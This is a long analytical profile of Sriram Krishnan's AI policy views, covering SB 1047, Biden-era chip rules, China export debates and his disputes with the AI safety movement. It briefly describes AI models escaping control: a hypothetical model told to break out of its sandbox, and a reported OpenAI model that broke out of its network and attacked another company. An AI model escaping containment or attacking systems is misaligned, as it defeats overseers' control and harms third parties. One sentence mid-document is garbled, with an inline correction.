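# Sriram Krishnan's views on AI, from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House

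## Krishnan's career and his route to the White House

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as the White House's senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. Before that he was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In office he argued that the United States is racing China, that it wins if the world runs on American chips and models, and that people who fear an AI catastrophe had gained too much say over policy. He had already said some of this as an investor, but the argument about China is hard to find before 2025.

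### Products, then investing

Krishnan earned a degree in information technology in India and moved to the United States in 2007 to work at Microsoft. He spent about six years there, mostly on the cloud computing service Azure, and then held senior product jobs at Facebook, Snap, Yahoo and Twitter, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*. According to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, he worked on Facebook's Audience Network, which sells advertising inside other companies' apps, and on Twitter's home timeline. These jobs were in consumer software and advertising, not AI research.

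Krishnan joined a16z in 2021. When Elon Musk bought Twitter the next year, with a16z among the backers, Krishnan went to Twitter as the firm's representative. He worked there with David Sacks, another investor and a friend of Musk's, who later brought him into government. In 2023 Krishnan moved to London to open a16z's first office outside the United States. Accounts of the office's purpose differ slightly. Axios reported that he focused on early-stage crypto companies, while his Milken Institute biography, which dates from his time in the White House, lists AI first, then crypto.

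Many people knew him best as a podcaster. In 2021 he and his wife, the technology entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, started a talk show on the audio app Clubhouse, with guests such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It later became The Aarthi and Sriram Show. Much of the AI commentary on the show comes from other people. The page for the episode *Marc Andreessen and Steven Sinofsky on AI sentience, ethics, love, jobs*, for instance, has a long list of quotations, all from the two guests. Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, has published strong opinions on AI, but working for the firm and hosting him on the show does not mean that Krishnan shares them.

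### What he said about AI before 2025

There is fairly little on record from Krishnan himself in those years. In 2023 he wrote an opinion column for The New York Times about websites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow closing off their users' posts to AI companies that wanted them as training data. He compared this to a castle raising its drawbridge and called for a new way for platforms and AI assistants to exchange value. In the column, he treats AI as a commercial problem between companies and hardly mentions safety.

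He went further in Forkast's *Why a16z chose London for its first non-US office*, an interview from around November 2023. He said large language models cost so much to train that two or three companies had done most of the work, and he did not want those companies to control AI even if good people ran them. He favored decentralization, through crypto and through what he calls open source. More exactly, he meant open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. He thought openness would draw in a worldwide community of programmers, and he linked it to the trust that comes from being able to inspect a system. He was open that his argument fit a16z's investments, mentioning that the firm had just led one in Gensyn, which tries to spread the training of models across many separate computers.

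The fullest statement by far is a podcast episode about SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models by state senator Scott Wiener. Krishnan and Ramamurthy released *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an episode of The Aarthi and Sriram Show, on 28 August 2024, minutes after the bill passed the state Assembly. Their guest was Martin Casado, who led much of a16z's AI investing. Casado said the bill would require a developer that spent more than $100 million on training a model to report its safety measures to a state agency, and would make the developer liable for a catastrophe if it had not followed best practice. The threshold was $10 million for people adapting an existing open model.

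Krishnan said at the start that he opposed the bill but would try to make the case for it. He argued that models were getting better every year, and that somebody might one day tell a capable one to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it, and do damage on the internet. A few checks on only the largest models, he said, might therefore be a sensible precaution that imposed little burden. He reminded Casado that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, sympathised with the worry. When Casado said that researchers had largely debunked the idea of emergent reasoning in language models, Krishnan replied that the question was not settled.

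He gave his own reasons later in the hour. He expected progress to level off soon, though perhaps not with the next model, partly because developers were running short of data. He also said that nobody had yet demonstrated harm, and he liked to challenge people to show him something a model could do that a college student with Google could not.

The forecast was wrong, and Krishnan has since dropped it. In July 2026 he told John Quinn, a lawyer whose firm represents a16z and who hosts the podcast Law, disrupted, that "we are riding this exponent" and that models would keep improving faster. In the same interview he described an OpenAI model that had broken out of its network and attacked another company, which is close to the hypothetical he had offered Casado two years earlier. His argument that AI had not yet caused harm is harder to judge. It may have fairly described the models of August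 2024. But the bill's supporters were worried about future models, as Krishnan had pointed out on the show, and they wanted rules in place before the first disaster, so the lack of past disasters does not rebut their case.

I think is not how Krishnan would rank them, but his best argument depends on neither claim.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "His best argument depends on neither claim."]

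Krishnan said that light rules do not stay light. His example was the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, which was meant to restrain the big social media companies but gave everyone cookie banners and helped those same companies because they could afford the lawyers. He then applied this to the safety plans that SB 1047 would have required. A year or two later, someone could compare the plans, notice that the makers of open models had promised less than their richer rivals, and use the plans to class open models as unsafe. This prediction about regulators rests on a loose analogy, since the GDPR also binds small firms, while SB 1047 had a $100 million spending threshold. Casado's answer was that start-ups would soon be spending that much. Still, the mechanism Krishnan described is specific, and it does not depend on how capable the models become.

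Towards the end, Krishnan called the bill's backers a "minor extremist school of thought" and said they had nearly got a law passed because one of them had reached a position of power. That seems inconsistent with his earlier reminder about Hinton and Bengio. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. By 2026 Krishnan was telling *Law, disrupted* that the bill would have made open models illegal in practice by exposing chief executives to personal criminal liability. That claim goes well beyond how Casado, a committed opponent of the bill, had described it on the show.

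People often call the camp opposed to the AI safety movement "accelerationist". The word comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. Tech Policy Press traces the term to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who posted as "Beff Jezos". Andreessen brought the outlook to a wider audience with a manifesto in October 2023. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* summarizes the manifesto as blaming regulation for stagnation and presenting faster development of technology, especially AI, as the only way forward. Krishnan does not use the label for himself in the Forkast interview, the SB 1047 episode or the conversation with Quinn. On his own show, he called the two sides "EA" and "optimism".

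### The policy he came in to change

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same week as the British government's AI Safety Summit (Platformer, *The case for a little AI regulation*). The order required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a size few if any models had then reached, and to share their safety test results. It did not create a licence or give officials the power to stop a release. Much of the rest covered discrimination, privacy, workers, visas for skilled AI researchers and the government's own use of AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and, Fortune (2025) reported, commissioned the AI Action Plan, which Sacks and Krishnan produced.

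The chip rule was a separate measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, in Biden's last days as president. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy essentially none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exemptions for small orders and approved data center operators. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, but did not restrict open-weight models. The Biden administration wanted to keep chips from reaching China through third countries and to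 keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied states. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

Krishnan later conflated the executive order with the chip rule. He told Law, disrupted that Biden's policy "purely focused on existential risks", and that the executive order Trump rescinded had made it hard for allies to get American technology. The first claim does not match the order's contents, and the second describes the chip rule much better than the order. His point about how allies reacted to the chip rule is stronger. He said that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, one ambassador after another complained to him that their countries helped the United States but still could not buy what an American teenager could. The rule's caps had not yet taken effect, but officials in countries such as Poland and Israel could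 already read them.

### The appointment and the post

Trump made Sacks his AI and crypto "czar" on 5 December 2024, with oversight of much of the administration's technology policy, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. Sacks recruited Krishnan, whose appointment followed on 22 December. Krishnan had announced in November that he was leaving a16z, before either man had an offer from Trump. His appointment set off an online backlash over his support for raising the country caps on green cards, and the backlash quickly turned openly racist. Axios pointed out that the job covered AI, not immigration.

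Krishnan's post was in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, came to direct. Trump announced that Krishnan would work with Sacks and help shape and coordinate AI policy across the government. An advisor like Krishnan does not need Senate confirmation and cannot sign orders, issue regulations or grant export licences. The president signs the orders, and the Commerce Department writes and enforces the chip rules. Krishnan had influence because he drafted policy, travelled with American delegations and had a president who listened to him. Trump said in December 2025 that things on AI "would not function well" without him.

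Krishnan told Law, disrupted that a few hours before his swearing-in, the White House called him over on a guest pass to explain DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had startled people by performing well at an apparently low cost. Officials up to the president wanted to know how it worked so well.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, to writing policy for AI companies at the White House. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks the industry ties of federal appointees, profiled him in August 2026 in its series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. The profile covers his years at large technology companies and his ties to a16z. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee and $12.5 million to Fairshake, which campaigns for the crypto industry. The group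 also counts $100,000 of a16z lobbying on technology, crypto and energy in 2024, and $30,000 on AI in health care in 2023. It presents this spending alongside the policies Krishnan worked on, including faster data center construction, chip exports and the challenge to state AI laws.

These facts show whom he associated with. They do not link any of his decisions to his holdings, and his employers made the donations. He held his opinions before he took the White House job, as the SB 1047 episode shows, but he formed them at a firm with money at stake. Casado said in that episode that he worked with private companies that would soon be doing training runs of the size the bill covered.

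Krishnan's most important potential conflict would be a continuing financial interest in a16z's funds, since venture partners often keep a share of the profits after they leave. Revolving Door Project gives no information on whether he kept one. The better-documented ethics dispute concerns Sacks and is not evidence about Krishnan's own finances. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows confidential financial disclosures. In March 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Sacks questions about possible crypto conflicts involving him and those working with him, according to Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures* (2025). By December, the dispute had moved to the ethics waivers that let Sacks make AI policy while holding technology investments, according to Michigan Public (2025).

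Krishnan answered a version of the charge before he took office. In August 2024, after joking with Casado about critics who called them tech billionaires, he said many of the bill's opponents were acting because "we passionately believe in this stuff". He may well have been sincere, but conflict-of-interest rules apply regardless of motive.

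## 2025: the race with China as a contest for market share

Once in office, Krishnan made the race with China the center of his public case on AI. He laid it out most fully at Axios and Politico conferences in September 2025, and went over much of it again with John Quinn in July 2026, a few weeks after leaving the White House.

Krishnan described the race as covering chips, the models that run on them and the applications built on those models, which he together calls the stack. The winner is the country whose stack most of the world uses, so "the metric is market share", he said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. At the Politico event he wanted the world to use American chips and models, "not Chinese models or Chinese chips", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

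Many countries want AI and cannot build all of it themselves. Krishnan argued that the United States should sell to them widely, because they will buy from China if it turns them away. At home, he thought the government should help companies get data centers and energy and otherwise keep out of their way. He told Law, disrupted that the idea was, in David Sacks's words, to let Silicon Valley "cook".

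All this assumes that early buyers stay. According to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), a summary of an interview from 19 May 2025, Krishnan compared the American stack to Windows and Office, made by Microsoft, his first American employer. A country buys American chips, tunes its models to them and builds applications on those models, and after a few years it would find it very hard to switch. The comparison suits chips better than models. Moving software off Nvidia's hardware is hard work, but a company can often replace one model with another fairly easily. Chinese models also run well on American chips, so a country could buy the chips without the rest of the American stack.

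Krishnan suggested to Axios that one could measure market share by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but it is very hard to find out how much the world uses Chinese systems.

### DeepSeek, Paris and the Gulf

Krishnan begins his own account with the DeepSeek briefing on the day he was sworn in. DeepSeek's R1 was one of a new type of model that reasons through a problem before answering. According to TBPN Digest, he said R1 had for a time been the only real competitor to OpenAI's o1, and he took it as a warning that the American lead was smaller than it had looked. Others thought Washington had overreacted. In August 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that R1 was good but well behind the best American models, and that a misleading story about its low cost had helped cause the panic.

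Krishnan also said in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Slams US Chip Rules, Trump’s AI Advisor Discusses Action Plan* (2025) that DeepSeek would not have appeared in Trump's first week if Biden had succeeded with export controls, the American rules on which countries and buyers may receive advanced chips. He blamed poor enforcement. That explanation is an argument for tighter controls on China, as Krishnan accepted in May 2025.

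Krishnan drew his argument about allies from the Paris AI summit. The ambassadors' complaints there are evidence that the Biden policy annoyed friendly governments, but not that any of them was about to turn to China, and he named no country that had. His precedent was 5G, where the Chinese company Huawei sold network equipment to much of the world before the United States had a good alternative to offer.

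In May 2025 Krishnan helped negotiate the AI agreements that Trump announced on a tour of the Gulf. Under the terms he described to Bloomberg, Gulf investors who build data centers in the region must pay for equal capacity in the United States, and American companies will run most of the chips. The terms also include security measures meant to stop anyone from shipping the chips to China or using them remotely from there. Asked why the United States did not keep all this computing power at home, he said that the Gulf states were rich and ambitious and would otherwise "go look elsewhere". TBPN Digest reported that they mainly wanted to run existing models at large scale, for uses such as health care, education and oil and gas processing, and were less interested in training new ones.

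### The AI Action Plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Krishnan wrote with Sacks and Michael Kratsios, came out on 23 July. Its section on exports is close to what he had been saying since the spring. The plan calls for selling the full stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and describes a failure to meet foreign demand as an "unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose export packages, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help close the deals.

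The plan is a nonbinding list of recommended actions, nearly all of them for federal agencies. The binding text on exports is an executive order from the same month, in which the White House gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program.

America's AI Action Plan also recommended restricting some exports more tightly. It proposed using location checks built into advanced chips to detect any that had reached a forbidden country, and monitoring buyers more closely where smuggling is likely. It called for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, since existing controls covered mainly the complete machines. Under the plan, allies were to adopt American controls too, and Washington should consider tariffs against any that sold China what the United States would not.

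Krishnan told Quinn that there was "a lot in there" about risk, and he was right. The AI Action Plan acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it recommends a research program on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and on keeping AI systems under control. It asks the Commerce Department's AI testing center to evaluate the most capable AI models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

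But the plan puts almost no duties on AI developers. The government would test models in partnership with the companies, and the plan does not propose giving anyone the power to delay a release. It treats risk mostly as a matter of national security and reliability. It includes research that could help people keep control of a very capable system, but does not say what happens if that research goes badly.

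### Two withdrawals, sixteen weeks apart

The dates confirm that Krishnan conflated Biden's executive order with the chip rule in his account to Quinn. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, did not stop enforcing the chip rule until 13 May, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

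A year later, congressional auditors found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce formally repealed the rule only in late 2026, after Krishnan had left (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

The mistake seems to be a slip of memory, since Krishnan had described the order and the rule to Bloomberg as two separate things in May 2025. Even with that corrected, his complaint about the rule still stands, but he overstated it when he said that allies could hardly get advanced chips under Biden. The rule favored approval for most countries even outside the group of closest allies, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

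### Selling chips to China

Krishnan's public position on selling chips to China changed. The dispute was over Nvidia's H20, which the company had made weaker so that it could sell it in China under earlier export controls. The administration restricted the chip anyway in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion.

On 21 May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. Krishnan answered him within hours. He agreed with Huang about the rest of the world, but said there was still "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to advanced chips once they were inside China, according to TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. He told Bloomberg that the chips had both civilian and military uses.

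That summer the administration reversed itself and let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for a cut of the revenue. By September Krishnan was defending the sales. "We're not giving them our best," he told the Politico audience, adding that China would not get many chips either. He compared this with Elon Musk's plan to run a million of Nvidia's newest chips by early the next year, Broadband Breakfast reported. He told Axios that every sale took revenue from Huawei, which makes competing chips, and so slowed its progress.

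Krishnan defended the restriction in May and the sales in September. He was a staff advisor speaking for an administration that had changed its policy, and his public statements do not show what he had recommended. His September reasons do not fully address his May worry, because an army can use last year's chips. The revenue deal is also hard to reconcile with a strategy of gaining market share. Axios noted that if more money helps Chinese companies build faster, taking money from American companies must slow them down.

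Earlier at the same Axios event, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued that even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models, so the United States gains market share in chips but loses it in models. Around then, Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Krishnan could take this as a sign that Beijing also thought the sales hurt Huawei. The order also shows a weakness in the idea of lock-in, which works poorly when a customer's government can order it to stop buying.

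### Who makes the chips and who uses them

Mowshowitz objected to the whole framework. He wrote that "what matters is who owns and uses the compute," or computing power, "not who manufactures" it. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips, both Nvidia's market share and China's capability increase. He thought DeepSeek had failed to release a successor to R1 by August 2025 because Beijing had made it use Huawei's chips, which weren't good enough. If so, a shortage of American chips was holding China back, and the H20 sales would relieve it.

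Mowshowitz also thought the word "race" had changed its meaning. AI companies compete for customers as other companies do, but they are also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He considered that race far more important. In his view, selling the most chips would not win it and might help the other side. He also did not think Americans would control a system much more capable than people just because it was American. The strength of this argument depends on AGI being fairly near, which Krishnan denied.

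This objection applies less to the Gulf agreements than to the H20 sales, because American companies were to run most of the chips in the Gulf and the security terms covered who could use them. Although his slogan was market share, Krishnan was in effect applying Mowshowitz's test when he negotiated those terms.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepted that the United States was in a race with China and asked what could make it lose. In late 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the cost of the safety laws under debate. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, while training a future model would cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity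 would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for later laws. Together, these costs would reduce the American advantage from tenfold to about 9.8 times.

For chip exports, he used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio was about 10, and if the government also allowed large sales of a newer Nvidia chip then under discussion, it fell to about 1.7. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, a 2% cost shortens the lead by three to six days, while a fall in the ratio from 10 to 1.7 shortens it by nine to eighteen months.

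The best reply for Krishnan's side came from the essayist Rohit Krishnan (no relation), in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He said that Alexander had counted the costs of compliance but not how much the rules would slow companies down. His example was Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department but slow the company by much more than that. He added that rules tend to accumulate and that talented young researchers may not want to work under them. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the slowdown, which would have to set American companies back most of a year to match the effect of the chip sales in Alexander's example. Nor does he defend those sales. He thinks chip embargoes are probably good, even though they help Huawei.

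Alexander was criticising Sacks, and his figure of 1.7 does not describe the limited H20 trade that Sriram Krishnan had defended. Export policy did loosen afterwards. Miller Chevalier noted that in January 2026 Commerce stopped presuming it would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began judging applications case by case. Alexander also responded on Huawei, arguing that China wants to make its own chips whatever the United States does, so it will use American ones while they are available and keep developing replacements.

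### The American lead in 2026

At the Politico event, Krishnan had spoken of "an insurmountable lead" if the United States built fast enough. In July 2026 he told Quinn that the race was still America's to lose, but added, "we don't have a big lead". Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, estimated it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). These are informed guesses, but they are close even though the two men disagree about most of AI policy. Both are shorter than the one to two years that Alexander had inferred from computing power.

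Copying may be part of the reason. The White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of extracting the abilities of an Anthropic model to build its open-weight Kimi K3. But Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own, and that ending the copying would slow them but not stop them.

The evidence on market share, Krishnan's own test, is mixed. When he asked Quinn which models he and his clients used, Quinn named Claude and OpenAI. His answer is some evidence of what American law firms use, but little evidence of what people use in Jakarta or Nairobi. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads. His source is OpenTools, a website about AI products, so the claim is weakly supported. If it is even roughly right, China leads in models by the measure Krishnan proposed,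 the number of tokens, though those models may still run on American chips.

Meanwhile the government has grown warier of selling those chips everywhere. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and in July it eased exports to the Emirates. But in November it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China. The same rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for chips in data centers abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from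 the new licences in the five countries, an arrangement much like the one Krishnan had negotiated in the Gulf.

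## August 2025 to early 2026: the dispute with the AI safety movement and over state laws

A strategy built on market share makes most sense if AGI is a long way off. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, Krishnan wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Opinion in Silicon Valley was moving the same way. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had seemed eager in January to say that AGI was near but by August was calling the term unhelpful. David Sacks made a separate argument that month. He wrote that several American companies had models of about the same quality, so no "godlike superintelligence" was pulling far ahead, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks was arguing against the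 idea that one system would suddenly leave all the others behind, while Krishnan's claim was about timing and is easier to check.

### What GPT-5 proved

Much of the disappointment came from the name. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) collected several replies to Krishnan in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. An X user called Prinz argued that OpenAI had put the label "GPT-5" on a cheap, fast model, when it could have given the name to o3 four months earlier or, four months later, to the experimental model that had just won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought OpenAI had overhyped GPT-5 and botched the launch, but that the model was about as good as expected from the trend. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI had released only one model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5,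 so the step to GPT-5 looked small.

Mowshowitz also thought a lot depended on what Krishnan meant by "imminent". He found Krishnan's view reasonable if the word meant within six months or a year, but he objected to people using that view to make policy as though AGI were decades away.

Krishnan could have pointed to better evidence than GPT-5. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In September, Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40%. Daniel Kokotajlo later moved back the date in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario he co-wrote in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Krishnan was angry at having been misled, according to *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. Marcus wrote that even Kokotajlo now thought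 AGI unlikely this decade. These misses are a fair reason to discount the same people's next forecasts. But a date some time after 2030 is still close enough to matter to a government planning power stations and chip factories.

AI progress did not slow down. In 2025, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* had cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put it at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of outside experts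 had that same month accepted an AI proof from OpenAI of half of a Millennium Prize problem. It showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The Quantum Insider reported that a start-up's AI system had also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run.

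Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and progress is easier in mathematics and coding because a computer can check most of the work. Still, Krishnan's claim has become a poor reason to stop preparing for AGI. He sounded different himself by July 2026. Besides his remark to *Law, disrupted* about "riding this exponent", he said that countries were only starting to recognize the consequences. Someone can expect fast improvement and still doubt that AGI is near, but GPT-5 was evidence against imminent AGI only if it showed that improvement had slowed.

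### The October 2025 post

Krishnan's longest criticism of the AI safety movement grew out of a quarrel that Sacks had started. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech in which he called modern AI a "real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was deeply afraid. He mainly proposed that people in AI tell the public what worried them and listen to the answers. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears and thought the two sides disagreed about the nature of the technology.

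Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts with a long commentary, which began with three explanations for the anger at Sacks. These dealt more with old quarrels than with Clark's speech. According to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Krishnan argued that the EA and AI safety lobby had been allied with the left and was angry at having lost influence and credibility. He wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that used its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", and warned that overregulation could hand the field to China. He also brought up open-source models.

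Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, agreed with part of this. Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2* quotes him as saying that AI safety groups had lobbied and been influential, particularly with the Biden administration, and that some might say too influential. He was also partly sympathetic on open source, since nobody knew at what point a model would become too powerful to publish. But he rejected the idea that safety researchers were upset about losing power, saying they feared a catastrophe and would fear it whoever was in office.

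Mowshowitz thought the three explanations had little to do with the anger, which he blamed on Sacks saying something false about a sincere speech. He added that polls on AI show almost no partisan split. That weakens the charge that AI safety is a left-wing cause, but it doesn't show which party the lobbyists had worked with, and Krishnan seems to have been right on that narrower point.

He then turned to the organizations' research. He said they had smart people, including friends of his, doing good technical work, but that their lack of "epistemic humility" and of a range of opinion among their staff "taints their technical work". He asked how they could protect the work if they were "evidence filtering as an organization". Mowshowitz answered that a shared outlook affects which questions people study much more than what they find, and that safety groups handle evidence far better than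 most. His claim about how the groups handle evidence is an insider's opinion. His point about the choice of questions is more useful, because outsiders can rerun an experiment but cannot easily see which experiments nobody thought to do.

Krishnan then asked how many employees had a p(doom), their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, below 10%. Mowshowitz said 10% was an exceptionally low threshold and 50% would be fairer, though he agreed that an organization where everybody is above 90% needs contact with other views. He also asked why people who saw little danger would want to work there. Such self-selection explains the lopsided staff, but it also helps Krishnan's case. If people join because they are already worried, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

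Krishnan's criticism of forecasting won more agreement. He asked why organizations such as Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in EA, paid for most forecasts of AI timelines, and why the forecasters did not come from more walks of life. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that forecasting had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. Mowshowitz replied that hardly anyone else would pay, and that the government should be doing it. He said people had tried asking outsiders, in experiments with "superforecasters", who have good records on other subjects, and that these forecasters predicted longer timelines and lower risks. He considered their answers nonsense, partly because the incentives were poor, but accepted that they should count somewhat against his own view.

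The funding charge also applies to others besides the forecasters. Transformer, which covered the dispute, has disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. But Open Philanthropy had also given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan for work on measuring AI's ability to do AI research, and Narayanan was one of three outsiders Krishnan had said safety groups ought to talk to. Krishnan had asked about bias. Sacks later made a much stronger charge, describing a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to turn the public against AI, Fortune (2025) reported.

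The other two outsiders were Sayash Kapoor, who works with Narayanan, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the safety movement. Safety researchers were engaging with Kapoor and Narayanan. Ó hÉigeartaigh had cited them in his last two papers, and Kapoor had just hosted a panel with Kokotajlo at The Curve, the conference where Clark gave his speech. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published a reply to six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits to how fast it can improve. Mowshowitz refused to engage with Weiss-Blatt, whom he accused of arguing in bad faith.

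Krishnan also asked how often safety groups talked to people who use, sell and adopt AI in ordinary life. Mowshowitz thought they should do so more, perhaps a lot more, for some kinds of research. Many people in these groups are software engineers who use AI all day, but that is not the same as talking to ordinary users. For research on what future systems will do, he thought there were still people to talk to and that safety groups probably talked to them too little, though it was not obvious that there were many such conversations to have.

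### PageRank and the "normal technology" view

Near the end of the post, Krishnan imagined someone in 1997 looking at PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. This person runs a "bio risk uplift study", a test of how much a tool would help somebody make a biological weapon, and concludes that search engines threaten mankind. He also imagined someone in the 1980s who worries about "microprocessor computational safety" and sees the steady improvement of chips as a sign of approaching doom. Such people, he wrote, could have stopped a lot of progress and ceded it to America's adversaries.

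Mowshowitz agreed that stopping search engines or microprocessors would have been a terrible idea. But he said almost nobody raised such alarms at the time, whereas many people are worried about AI, and some were worried long before it worked. This argument is only moderately persuasive, since many people have been wrong about new technologies before. A better objection is that a competent study in 1997 would probably have found that PageRank gave very little help to someone trying to make a weapon, and Google would have carried on. Krishnan's example works only if the study goes wrong. The AI Action Plan, which Krishnan had helped write three months earlier, recommended testing advanced models for this danger.

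Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mowshowitz both thought the real disagreement was over whether AI is a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or is heading for superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that by working together, people could prepare for superintelligence and lose little if AI turned out to be normal. But he saw real tradeoffs if a break with the past was likely within about ten years, and Mowshowitz added that delaying preparation would make those tradeoffs worse.

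Narayanan and Kapoor's later work supports Krishnan less than he might have expected. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Rishi Bommasani called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and institutions will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Pointing to that gap is probably the best remaining argument for doubting that AGI is near, and it is a much more careful argument than one based on GPT-5.

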